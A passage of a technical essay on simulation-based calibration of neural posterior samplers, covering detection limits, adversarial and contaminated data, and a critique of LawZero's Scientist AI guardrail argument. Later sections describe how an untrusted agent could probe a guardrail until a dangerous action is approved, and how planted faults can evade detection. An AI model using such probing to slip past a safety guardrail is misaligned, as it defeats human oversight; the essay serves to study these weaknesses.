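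A histogram mostly hides the excess, because its lowest bar combines rank 0 with many other ranks. With 20 bins, that bar should contain 50 ranks on average, give or take 7, and the fault raises the average to 59.5. The table compares the tests when the sampler fails this way on 1% of datasets.

| Result, from the same 1,000 ranks | Probability, correct sampler | Probability, faulty sampler |
|---|---|---|
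| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects | 5% | about 7% |
| Lowest of 20 bars rises above its 99% band | at most 0.5% | about 10% |
| Lowest of 50 bars rises above its 99% band | at most 0.5% | about 30% |
| Simultaneous band rejects | 5% | at least 85% |

The 50-bin row follows Talts and colleagues' advice to keep about 20 ranks in each bin. Even when the bar rises above the band, an analyst may reasonably ignore it, because about four in ten correct samplers will have at least one of their 50 bars outside the band.

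This advantage exists only when the failures are extreme. If the sampler's draws are too high by 1.35 posterior standard deviations on B, only about 4% of the ranks there are 0, so ten bad datasets add fewer than 0.5 zeros to the count on average. If its posteriors on B are too wide, the ranks move to the middle, where chance variation is largest.

### A limit on every test that uses simulated datasets

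A better statistic can find rarer errors, but beyond some point no statistic helps. This limit applies to any procedure that takes N datasets drawn from the prior predictive distribution, with their true parameters and the sampler's draws, and either accepts or rejects the sampler. The procedure may use any test quantities and any number of draws, provided that it rejects a correct sampler with probability at most α.

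Imagine running the procedure on the faulty sampler and on an exact one, with the same simulated datasets and the same random numbers. The two samplers differ only on B. If none of the N datasets falls in B, both return identical draws and the procedure must reach the same verdict. So there are only two ways for it to reject the faulty sampler. Either it would have rejected the exact sampler too, which has probability at most α, or at least one dataset fell in B, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Therefore

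power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The table gives this limit for α = 5%. The second-to-last column shows how many datasets are needed for a 95% chance that at least one falls in B, which is about 3/ε. The last column shows how many are needed for a half-size failure to reach the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's threshold.

| Mass ε | Limit, N = 90 | Limit, N = 1,000 | Limit, N = 10,000 | 95% chance of one hit | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, half-size failure |
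|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 65% | 100% | 100% | 300 | 74,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 14% | 68% | 100% | 3,000 | 7.4 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.01% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 3 million | 7.4 trillion |

When ε is well above 1/N, the limit is close to 100%, and whether the analyst finds the fault depends on the choice of statistic. When ε is far below 1/N, no test does much better than rejecting at random. For example, with 10,000 simulated datasets and an error on one dataset in a million, the best possible test at the 5% level rejects the faulty sampler at most 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that ignores the ranks and rejects at random.

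The limit is also optimistic, because a single hit is rarely enough to show an error. With L = 999 and N = 1,000, a correct sampler produces one rank of 0 on average, so one more from B would not stand out.

The argument also applies to tests that don't use ranks. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) evaluate samplers on test pairs of parameters and observations, 2,000 by default. For most tasks, they replace each true parameter with one draw from the sampler and measure how much the new pairs differ from the originals, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart. The same limit applies here, where ε is the probability of B under the distribution of the test pairs. If the sampler fails on one observation in 100,000, there is a 98% chance that none of the 2,000 pairs contains such an observation,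 in which case no measure of distance can reveal the fault.

### Why data-dependent test quantities do not help

The density ratio exposes every wrong sampler in principle, but it does not solve this problem. The theorem behind it guarantees that a wrong sampler's exact rank distribution is not uniform, but an analyst would need infinitely many simulations to know that distribution. The theorem also does not establish how large the difference from uniform is, and the mixture formula limits it to at most ε.

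The choice of test quantity can change H. If the sampler's posteriors are far too wide on B, the ranks of θ gather in the middle and the gap is at most ε/2. But the true parameter is then closer to the centre of the sampler's draws than almost every draw is, so ranking by distance from that centre gives ranks close to 0 and raises the gap to nearly ε. Ranking by the density ratio is similarly useful for every kind of error. The choice of quantity can matter a great deal when a few dozen datasets fall in B, but it makes no difference when none do.

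A tester also cannot focus the pooled test on B by choosing a quantity that equals θ for datasets in B and zero for all others. Outside B, the quantity is zero for both the true parameter and every draw, so their values tie. SBC breaks ties at random, so those ranks are uniform and the pooled distribution is the same mixture as before.

The theorem also holds only up to sets of probability zero. When the data are continuous, any single dataset has probability zero, so a sampler could be wrong at exactly one observation and still pass for every test quantity, even with unlimited simulations. A neural network that varies smoothly with its input can't be wrong only at an isolated point, so the observations where it fails have positive probability, but that probability can be 10⁻⁶ or less.

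Modrák and colleagues write that adding test quantities helps little when errors are small everywhere, because if a posterior is close to correct, the test quantities will be close to correct too. If the tester corrects for multiple testing, adding quantities also means that each one has to pass a stricter threshold, which lowers the power to detect a diluted error in any one of them.

### The prior determines the mass of the failing set

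How often the same fault appears can depend on the prior. In the Gaussian model, 1% of datasets have a measurement above 3.29 when the prior standard deviation is 1, and 7% do when it is 2.

The test of INLA by Talts and colleagues is a real example. The method's trouble with counts near zero caused only a slight excess of low ranks. Their prior for baseline HIV prevalence reflected national figures worldwide, which range from 0.3% to 20%. They judged INLA a good approximation for a country like Kenya, where prevalence is about 5.4%, but inappropriate for Australia, where it is 0.1% and a similar survey would return too many zeros. A mild result under the worldwide prior is therefore weak evidence of how INLA performs on Australian data.

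### How many datasets current studies use

Published checks of neural samplers often use between about a hundred and a few thousand datasets.

At the low end, Seyed Mahmoud, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements*, trained a network to infer the stiffness and yield strength of a metal from a test in which a small ball presses into a thin sample. They had 300 simulations and held back 90 for SBC, with 2,000 posterior draws for each. The 95% intervals for stiffness contained the true value in 86 of the 90 cases, very close to the nominal rate. A failing set with a mass of 1% would contribute about one case on average, and 40% of the time it would contribute none. (They chose the parameters with a Latin hypercube, which spreads points evenly over their range, so the 90 cases aren't quite independent,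 but the average is the same.)

*Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (Bonart, 2026) describes a method that learns an approximate likelihood for photographs of holes in a thin liquid film and then samples the posterior with MCMC. Bonart ran simulation-based calibration on 200 simulated datasets with 200 draws each, and 196 of the runs finished. The chi-squared, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and simultaneous-band tests found no fault in any of the 13 parameters.

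This problem was small enough for Bonart to run the physical model directly and obtain a reference posterior for one synthetic dataset. The learned version put the noise scale, one of the 13 parameters, about two thirds of a posterior standard deviation too high. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is about 0.13 after correcting for 13 parameters. If the same shift affected every dataset, the gap in the ranks would be about 0.26, and SBC would almost certainly find it. But if the shift affected only a third of datasets, the pooled gap would be about 0.09, and the test would usually miss it. Bonart concludes that it is still necessary to compare against direct sampling on a problem small enough to allow it.

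The four runs that did not finish had the four smallest true noise scales in the study. Bonart reports that they change no verdict, but a time limit can remove the datasets that are hardest for a sampler. SBC on the remaining runs then tests the sampler on a different distribution of data, in which the observations that make it fail may have less probability or none.

Benchmark papers use larger test sets. In *OneFlowSBI*, Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) present a single network that can sample the posterior, the likelihood and other distributions. They checked interval coverage on 1,000 test pairs for each of ten standard tasks and found posterior coverage close to the nominal rate on eight. If a sampler is perfect except on 1% of datasets, where its 90% intervals always miss, overall coverage falls from 90% to 89.1%. With 1,000 pairs, that drop is about one standard error.

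The table compares these test sizes with two older examples: the original SBC experiments and the eclipsing-binaries study of 4,999 simulated systems.

| Study | Datasets N | Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold | Expected hits if ε = 1% | Chance of no hit if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyed Mahmoud and colleagues | 90 | 0.143 | 0.9 | 91% |
| Bonart | 196 | 0.097 | 2 | 82% |
| Nautival and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.043 | 10 | 37% |
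| Eclipsing binaries | 4,999 | 0.019 | 50 | 0.7% |
| Talts and colleagues, largest runs | 10,000 | 0.014 | 100 | under 0.01% |

The thresholds are for one parameter, with no correction for testing several. Every row's threshold is above 0.01, so none of these studies could reliably detect a total failure on 1% of datasets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The last three could with a test that is sensitive to extreme ranks, if they used enough draws per dataset.

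Test data are scarcest when they have to come from real experiments. Ruhlmann and colleagues correct a simulation-trained sampler using a small set of real observations with known parameters, as few as ten in some trials, and warn that SBC may have limited sensitivity when true pairs are available only from such a set. If a sampler fails on 1% of observations, there is a 61% chance that a test with 50 pairs includes none of them.

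Elsewhere, researchers can partly choose the number of datasets. Nautival and colleagues report that their network draws 10,000 samples in about two seconds or less. At two seconds per dataset, it would take under two hours to process 3,000 datasets, which would give a 95% chance of reaching a failing set with a mass of 0.1%. The same chance of reaching a set with a mass of 10⁻⁶ would require three million datasets and more than two months of sampling, plus the computation needed to simulate the datasets.

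### More datasets or more draws per dataset

N determines how many datasets the test covers, and L determines how precisely it can place the true parameter within the sampler's output for each one. Increasing L cannot make up for a small N, because even perfect knowledge of the sampler's output on 90 datasets gives no information about its output on other datasets.

In the study with 90 datasets and 2,000 draws, for example, each scaled rank is accurate to about 0.01 or better, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is 0.143. Doubling the number of draws, L, would hardly change the test. Doubling the number of datasets, N, would lower the threshold to 0.101 and double the expected number of datasets that fall in any set of observations where the sampler fails.

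Modrák and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed total number of draws, sensitivity is likely to be highest when N and L are of the same order of magnitude. This is often impractical with MCMC, because each new dataset requires a warm-up, and checking that the chain has converged typically takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws. They see little benefit in taking many more than 100 draws per dataset unless there are many thousands of simulations. An amortized sampler needs no warm-up, so the number of datasets depends mainly on how much computation the simulator needs.

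Their advice suits errors that affect the bulk of the ranks. For rare and extreme failures, L matters more, because a correct sampler produces a rank of 0 with probability 1/(L + 1). Take 1,000 datasets again, with every draw too high on 1% of them:

| Draws L | Expected ranks of 0, correct sampler | Expected ranks of 0, faulty sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 99 | 10 | 20 |
| 999 | 1 | 11 |
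| 99,999 | 0.01 | 10 |

With nine draws, the excess is within chance variation. With 99,999, even one rank of 0 would be suspicious, and the test does nearly as well as any test could with 1,000 datasets. But it would also pick up slight errors in the far tails of the sampler's output on ordinary datasets. Neural samplers probably have many of these errors, and few of them matter to an analyst who only wants a 95% interval.

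### How much failure a pass rules out

Passing the test can put an upper limit on the mass of the failing set B, but the limit depends on the kind of failure and on the test. Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 datasets and finds a largest gap of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.043. With 95% confidence, the true rank distribution lies within 0.043 of the observed one, so the true gap is at most 0.073. If the sampler is exact outside B, failures that push every rank to one end can affect at most about 7% of datasets. Failures that shift the rank distribution half as far can affect up to about 15%.

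The extreme ranks give a much tighter limit on severe failures. Suppose L = 999 and just one of the 1,000 ranks is 0. With 95% confidence, the probability of a rank of 0 is then below 0.47%, so datasets on which every draw is too high make up less than 0.47% of the prior predictive distribution. This limit holds even if the sampler is wrong elsewhere, because errors on other datasets cannot remove a rank of 0. The same calculation for ranks of L gives the limit for datasets on which every draw is too low.

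If none of the N simulated datasets shows a failure, and the test would have detected any failure that occurred, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. This is 0.3% for 1,000 datasets and 0.03% for 10,000, and it stays above zero for any finite N.

These limits concern how often the sampler fails. Ranks contain almost no information about how badly it fails, because the rank is 0 whether the draws are ten posterior standard deviations too high or ten thousand. A sampler that passes may therefore still have a large average error in its posterior means, if its error is enormous on a few datasets that were not simulated in the test.

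## Could a trained sampler be right on typical data and wrong on chosen data?

Targeted bias is an error concentrated on particular observations because of what those observations are. Three premises together make it a serious possibility for amortized samplers. The first, supported by theory, is that training does little to correct errors on rare data. The second, supported by experiments, is that real networks are much less accurate on some data than on others. The third is that the largest errors could fall on the observations that matter most, which depends on how the observations are chosen.

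### A rare error adds little to the training loss

A trained network's average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's output, averaged over simulated datasets. If the network is exact outside the failing set B, this excess equals the mass ε of B times the average divergence on B. In the Gaussian model, a shift of d posterior standard deviations gives a divergence of d²/2. The table shows how much such a shift on B adds to the average loss.

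| Shift on B | Divergence on B | Added loss, ε = 1% | Added loss, ε = 0.1% | Added loss, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.0045 | 0.0000045 |
| 10 standard deviations | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

Most of these amounts are hard to notice. Even for an exact sampler, the loss on a single simulation in the Gaussian model has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the average over 10,000 held-out simulations has a standard error of 0.007. A three-standard-deviation shift on 0.1% of datasets would add less than that to the loss. Comparing two networks on the same simulations removes most of this noise, but it reveals an error on B only if some of the simulations fall in B. Similarly, with 100,000 training simulations and ε = 10⁻⁶, there is a 90% chance that none falls in B, and then the training loss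 does not depend on the network's output there.

The loss penalises very large errors heavily. A shift of 100 standard deviations on 0.1% of datasets adds 5 to the average loss, which a developer would probably notice, while the pooled ranks in SBC move by at most 0.1% however large the shift. A small excess loss therefore limits how common large errors can be, although the analyst rarely knows the excess. If it is 0.01, at most about 0.2% of datasets can have a divergence of 4.5 or more.

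A low training penalty for errors on B also doesn't cause an error there. The output on B then depends mostly on how the network extrapolates from other data, and the extrapolation may be right.

A simple design choice can make a trained sampler wrong on chosen data. Suppose a programmer clips measurements in the Gaussian model to between −4 and 4 before they enter the network, to keep training stable. This affects 0.47% of simulated measurements. The network receives 4 whether the measurement is 4.3 or 10, so its best possible output for any measurement above 4 is the average of the true posteriors for all such measurements, which is centred on 2.21. This is nearly right for a measurement of 4.3, where the true centre is 2.15. For a measurement of 10, the true centre is 5, so the output is too low by almost four posterior standard deviations.

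The clipping adds less than 0.0002 to the average loss, and further training cannot remove the error. The network also passes SBC for θ with any number of simulations, because it returns the exact posterior given the clipped measurement. So a trained sampler can be right on typical data and badly wrong on a chosen observation, even when training succeeds.

### Small targeted changes to the data

In the best-known experiments on uneven errors in neural samplers, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023, *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*) trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of six tasks, including models of epidemics, predators and prey, and the voltage of a nerve cell. For each of 10,000 held-out datasets per task, they then searched for the small change that would most alter the network's posterior. The search took 200 steps, each in the direction that most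 increased the divergence between the posteriors before and after the change.

Barely visible changes to the data drastically altered the posteriors. As the changes grew, the networks became overconfident about wrong parameter values, and their intervals often missed the true values. For every task except a linear Gaussian model, the effects of targeted changes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of random changes of the same size.

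That last comparison is weaker evidence of network error than it looks, because an exact posterior is also more sensitive to some changes than to others. One task is to infer three parameters from a noisy 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. A three-parameter posterior responds to only a few directions of change in the image, and a random change lies almost entirely in the others. If the exact posterior is close to normal and changing the image mainly moves its centre, the most effective targeted change should have roughly 260 to 780 times the effect of a random one. In the linear Gaussian task, with ten parameters and ten data values, the factor is at most ten.

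Other results from the same study are better evidence. When Gloeckler and colleagues simulated new data from the altered posteriors, the results resembled neither the original observation nor the changed one. For some tasks, they also used MCMC to estimate the true posterior for the changed data and confirmed that the network's estimate was poor. Different types of network trained on the same simulator were vulnerable on different datasets, whereas errors due only to the exact posterior's sensitivity would have been the same for all of them. Some of the vulnerable datasets came from regions with plenty of training simulations, not just from the tails of the prior, where training data are scarce.

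The study also supports the premise about training loss. It added a penalty to the loss that discourages the posterior from changing quickly with the data. As the penalty's strength changed, accuracy on ordinary data stayed almost constant while robustness varied a great deal. Networks with nearly the same average loss can therefore behave very differently on particular observations.

The penalty made the networks much more robust, including one for a 31-parameter simulator of three neurons in a crab's stomach. It raised the average training time for one type of network from 60 to 250 seconds, compared with 2,790 seconds for the slowest alternative. It also made posteriors wider, and a strong enough penalty would produce a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior. Averaging several networks or adding random noise to the training data barely helped.

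Using a posterior distribution over the network's weights is not a reliable defence either. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that Bayesian neural networks, which use such a posterior, were highly susceptible to targeted changes to their inputs on prediction tasks. This was true even when the weights were sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate form of MCMC. These networks predict labels and are not amortized samplers, but the result shows that a good posterior over weights does not guarantee stable outputs.

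### Contaminated data

Data can also be corrupted without an attacker. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, added stray observations to datasets and measured how much a network's estimates changed.

In their first test, a network estimated the mean of a normal distribution from 10 to 100 observations, nearly all within a few units of zero. The researchers then added one observation anywhere between −100 and 100. With n original observations, this moves the exact posterior mean by the added value divided by n + 2, so with n = 20 a value of 100 moves it by about 4.5. The network's estimates moved by the same amount, so it extrapolated correctly far beyond its usual training data. The change was large because the statistical model makes no allowance for outliers.

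Their second test used the drift diffusion model, which describes a quick decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two boundaries. One of its parameters is the non-decision time, the part of the reaction time spent seeing the stimulus and pressing the button. For a simple version of the model, a network was as accurate as MCMC, and SBC showed no bias. They excluded 29 of the 500 test datasets because MCMC had not converged on them.

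For a larger version, they trained another network and added a single false response to 200 ordinary ones. A response faster than one second made the network underestimate the non-decision time and overestimate the distance between the boundaries. An exact posterior would also change with such a response, since the non-decision time cannot exceed the fastest genuine reaction. But when they replaced several responses with ones of 10 milliseconds, the network's average non-decision time became negative. An exact posterior could not produce that, because the prior rules out negative times.

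To make the network more robust, Wu and colleagues replaced 10% of the training responses with random guesses whose response times came from a heavy-tailed distribution. The new network gave acceptable estimates until about 25% of the responses in one condition were false, while the original broke down with a single false response. But on clean data, the new network was 12% to 24% less accurate than the original, depending on the parameter.

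The difference affected conclusions from a real experiment in which three people judged whether patterns of pixels were bright or dark. People usually decide on less evidence when told to respond quickly. The robust network's estimates from the raw data showed this effect, but the standard network's estimates did not, because a few very fast responses had distorted them.

More recently, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) treated such failures as a general limit of amortization in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. They ran simulations that varied the sample size, the noise distribution, the sparsity of the problem and the number of peaks in the posterior. They write that amortized methods lose accuracy and stability once the data-generating process departs from the training conditions.

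### Rare data and data outside the model

Some of the altered datasets in these experiments are rare but possible under the model, so SBC would eventually generate similar ones. Others are practically or strictly impossible. SBC can't show whether the sampler is accurate on those, because it tests a sampler only on data simulated from the model.

In the digit task of Gloeckler and colleagues, the first kind turns gradually into the second. The simulator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel, so the noise along any fixed direction in image space also has a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares this value with the size of the targeted changes.

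| Size of change, relative to typical variation in the data | Absolute length | Noise standard deviations | Chance that noise alone goes that far in a given direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 3 in 10 million |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | less than 10⁻²³ |

The chances are only a rough guide, since a different digit might explain the changed image better, but they suggest that an ordinary SBC run could generate data like those produced by the smallest changes and would practically never generate data like those produced by the largest. In the epidemic task, some changes produced data that the simulator cannot generate. One altered dataset showed infections rising again after they had almost disappeared, even though the researchers had kept every value within the range of the test data.

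When the model gives a dataset zero probability, Bayes' theorem does not define a posterior for it, so the sampler has no correct output to match. The problem is then in the model, and analysts need separate checks of whether it fits the data. When the probability is positive but tiny, the posterior exists and the sampler can get it wrong, as the clipped network does for a measurement of 10.

The mass ε is also how often the model generates observations on which the sampler fails. If real datasets come from another distribution, the failure rate in use is the probability of B under that distribution, which can be far higher than ε. If someone deliberately picks an observation from B, the failure rate is 100%.

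### Accidental, selected and planted bias

An error can come to coincide with an important observation in three ways.

The first way is by accident, when an important observation happens to fall where the network has errors. Scientists are often most interested in unusual events, which makes this more likely because training data for those events are scarce.

Selection can produce a bias even when the errors are random. Suppose a research group trains 20 networks, and each one's estimate for the real dataset has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 posterior standard deviations. If the group publishes the highest estimate, it will be too high by about 0.56 posterior standard deviations on average. SBC would have trouble detecting the errors of the network that produced it. If that network's errors on other datasets are of similar size and equally likely to be up or down,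 they move the pooled ranks by only about 0.01, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 17,000 datasets before its threshold falls that low.

The data can also be selected. The 2023 study searched for the observations on which each network did worst, without changing the network. Such a search can find failures on sets of observations that random simulation would almost never hit.

Third, someone can deliberately build the error into the sampler. Cryptographic theory shows that a planted fault can be infeasible to find by querying the system that contains it.

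An attacker can also bias the data and leave the sampler alone. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that steer a posterior by deleting some observations and repeating others. For example, the attack narrows the posterior for a regression coefficient mostly by duplicating observations with extreme values of the corresponding input, and widens it by deleting them. A perfect sampler would return the manipulated posterior and pass SBC.

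### Why the question arises for Scientist AI

A bias on a few rare datasets is a limited problem for most scientific uses, but it is more serious when a system's safety depends on its answers to particular questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

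LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, has since developed a formal safety argument for the proposal. In the version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. Given some context, it returns the probability that a statement is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might be relevant to the statement. The Predictor estimates how probable these facts are, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them.

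The Predictor is an amortized approximation to a posterior, and the Explainer is a learned proposal. Both can be accurate on average and wrong on particular queries. For example, if the Explainer generates a crucial hypothesis in only one of every 1,000 samples, an average over 50 samples will miss it 95% of the time, and reweighting those samples cannot restore it.

Bengio and his co-authors recognise that average calibration is not enough. They also want the Predictor to be rarely confident when the true posterior is not. For instance, it should seldom give a probability below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. They argue that the share of queries with such errors approaches zero as training continues, but that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. Anyone making the safety argument has to explain why these would not include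 the queries that matter most.

### LawZero's argument that dangerous errors are unlikely

The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of H by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. (If the probability of harm rises from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7.) A Predictor counts as dangerous if, under the true posterior, using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable total.

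Bengio and colleagues argue in three steps that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

1. The harms they consider are hard to bring about. They require many wrong safety judgements, or very large errors, and the judgements must fit together. A Predictor would have to keep rating dangerous steps as safe across many queries or many users.
2. Few Predictors make this particular pattern of errors. Even among Predictors with the same training loss, nearly all have their errors somewhere else.
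3. Training does not favour the dangerous ones. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice of a final version rewards it for what happens after its answers are used.

The last step rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, which could reward a system for steering events. The formal version requires training to treat equally probable futures symmetrically. The paper illustrates this with a random walk whose steps depend on the Predictor's published forecasts. A Predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the walk towards a point on the right without also steering it equally towards the matching point on the left. It could still steer the walk towards the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image.

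The steps lead to a bound. Divide Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R_shell be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised, and let C_bad be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

Within each band, the fraction of dangerous Predictors starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The only hard part of the proof is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small.

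The paper illustrates how small R_shell might be with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages per user, or 10,000 in all. Suppose also that 1% of Predictors at a given loss would misjudge any one message. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors that misjudge all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence.

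The argument also includes a remedy for the low weight of rare data in training. Its safety-query coverage requirement is that queries relevant to H together make up at least a fixed share of the training objective, whatever their natural frequency. If that share is 1% instead of one in a million, the same error across all of these queries adds 10,000 times as much to the loss.

This is a substantial answer to the worry about accidental bias. Training has little effect on rare data, so it leaves errors there uncorrected, but it does not push them towards any particular harm. If nothing else pushes them that way, a long sequence of errors that all serve one plan is improbable.

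### Harms that need only one wrong answer

The argument depends on harms that require many errors, and a calculation with the paper's simplest model shows how much. In that model, a Predictor's errors form a vector with one coordinate for each query. Within a loss band, the vector has a fixed length and points in a random direction. Suppose there are a million queries and the harm depends on m of them. The table gives the fraction of Predictors for which those m queries account for at least twice their average share of the total squared error.

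| Queries the harm depends on | Fraction of Predictors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | about 1 in 80 million |
| 10,000 | less than 10⁻⁶⁷⁷ |

For a single query, only about one Predictor in 640 has a squared error as large as ten times the average. So dangerous Predictors need not be rare when one wrong answer is enough to cause harm, for example by approving an irreversible action. Bengio and his co-authors explicitly exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation from their guarantee, and a bias at one chosen observation is such a mistake.

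A system that uses the guardrail may also search for the guardrail's mistakes. In the paper's design, the surrounding software can combine an untrusted agent with the Predictor, which checks the actions the agent proposes. If each dangerous action has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrongly approved, an agent that tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learns from earlier refusals could do better, much as targeted searches did better than random changes in the 2023 study.

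In this situation, the Predictor needs no hidden goal and its training can satisfy every requirement, because the agent selects the data. The paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial queries, although the paper says the design should give some protection against them. The system would treat untrusted text as a record of what someone wrote and would not follow instructions in it.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody has curated the training data to produce a particular effect. Recording who said what offers some protection against false claims, because a claim then counts only as evidence that somebody made it. It probably offers less protection against someone deleting or duplicating records, which can distort the posterior even if every remaining record is true.

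### Errors with a common cause

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ also depends heavily on a Predictor's errors being independent across messages. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 generally fails to recognize gradual manipulation and therefore misjudges all 10,000 messages in the chatbot example. The fraction of dangerous Predictors is then at least 10⁻⁴, however rarely the others fail. This is compatible with the assumption that 1% of Predictors misjudge any single message.

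A neural network's errors on different observations can plausibly share a cause, because the same weights produce every answer. In the Gaussian example, clipping the input makes the network wrong about every very large measurement. Gloeckler and colleagues found that similar types of network were vulnerable on partly similar data, and that averaging several networks barely improved robustness. This suggests that even separately trained networks can make some of the same errors.

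Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are can fail if the errors needed for harm lie in directions where many different Predictors have almost the same loss. The coverage requirement makes this less likely by increasing the loss from errors on safety queries. But it sets a minimum weight for those queries as a group, not for each kind. If safety queries make up 1% of the objective and a blind spot affects one in 10,000 of them, the blind spot has a weight of one in a million.

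These objections weaken the argument more when a harmful plan repeats one kind of manipulation, because even 10,000 repetitions may require only one blind spot. A plan with many different stages would require many different kinds of blind spots, and that combination could still be extremely rare.

### What experiments could establish

The paper proposes testing the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Researchers could also check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as gradient size, predicts which Predictors are dangerous. If so, training might favour those Predictors by accident, and C_bad could be large.

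Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses in such a search would refute the claim that R_shell is small. The authors say that finding none could not prove the claim, and that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Even with a perfect test for danger, finding no dangerous Predictor in 100 independent training runs would show only that fewer than about 3% of runs produce one, with 95% confidence. To support a figure near 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, researchers would need a theoretical argument about how errors in trained networks depend on one another.

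## Stratified tests: checking groups of datasets separately

A stratified test groups the simulated datasets by some feature of the data and runs SBC on each group. A stratum A is a set of datasets that share such a feature, and its mass π is its prior predictive probability. In the Gaussian model, for example, positive and negative measurements form two strata with π = 1/2 each.

This split exposes the sign-dependent sampler, whose errors cancel in the pooled ranks. Within each stratum, its ranks differ from uniform by up to 0.25. If the tester allows a 5% false-alarm rate across both strata, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls to 0.25 at about 35 datasets per stratum, or 70 in total. The sign-flipping test quantity needs about 30 in total, but the tester then has to guess both the feature the errors vary with and their directions.

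### Select on the data, never on the parameter

Stratifying is valid because selecting simulated pairs by y alone leaves θ̃ an exact posterior draw. Among the pairs with y in A, the joint density is

p(θ̃, y | y in A) = p(θ̃ | y) p(y) / π.

The density of y among these pairs is p(y)/π. Dividing their joint density, p(θ̃, y)/π, by it leaves p(θ̃ | y), the same posterior as before. A correct sampler therefore has uniform ranks in every stratum. This also holds if pairs are selected at random, as long as the probability of keeping a pair depends only on y.

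Selecting by θ breaks the rule. Suppose a tester of the Gaussian model keeps only pairs with θ > 1 to study large effects. For a measurement of 1.4, a correct sampler draws from N(0.7, 1/2), and 66% of that distribution lies below 1. Every kept θ̃ is above 1, so all the ranks for this measurement fall in roughly the top third of the range. The table shows the ranks of a correct sampler under different selections.

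| Pairs in the test | Lowest tenth | Lower half | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Only y > 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Only θ > 1 | 0.1% | 8% | 39% |
| θ always set to 2 | under 0.01% | 2% | 57% |

*Rejection sampling*, a tutorial for the R package SBC, demonstrates the rule with a normal model of ten observations. Keeping only simulations whose true mean exceeded 3 made a correct sampler fail clearly within 200 datasets. The sampler still passed with 1,000 datasets when the tutorial kept only simulations whose observations averaged more than 5, although this discarded more than 99% of simulations.

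The last row of the table corresponds to the common shortcut of fixing θ at one reasonable value. Andrew Gelman, one of the developers of Stan, has written that he and his colleagues often do this because a weak prior can generate data far from anything they care about. He adds that with θ fixed, no general statement about calibration holds, even for a perfect sampler. Drawing θ from a different prior has the same problem. A tester who does this to reach rare data faster has to weight each rank by the ratio of the original prior density to the new one.

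The rule also covers runs that a tester drops because the sampler failed to converge. The SBC tutorial treats such filtering as selection on data and warns that the result applies only to datasets that would pass the same filter. Strictly, the filter must also not depend on the particular values drawn. For instance, discarding every run with a low posterior mean would distort the ranks of a correct sampler.

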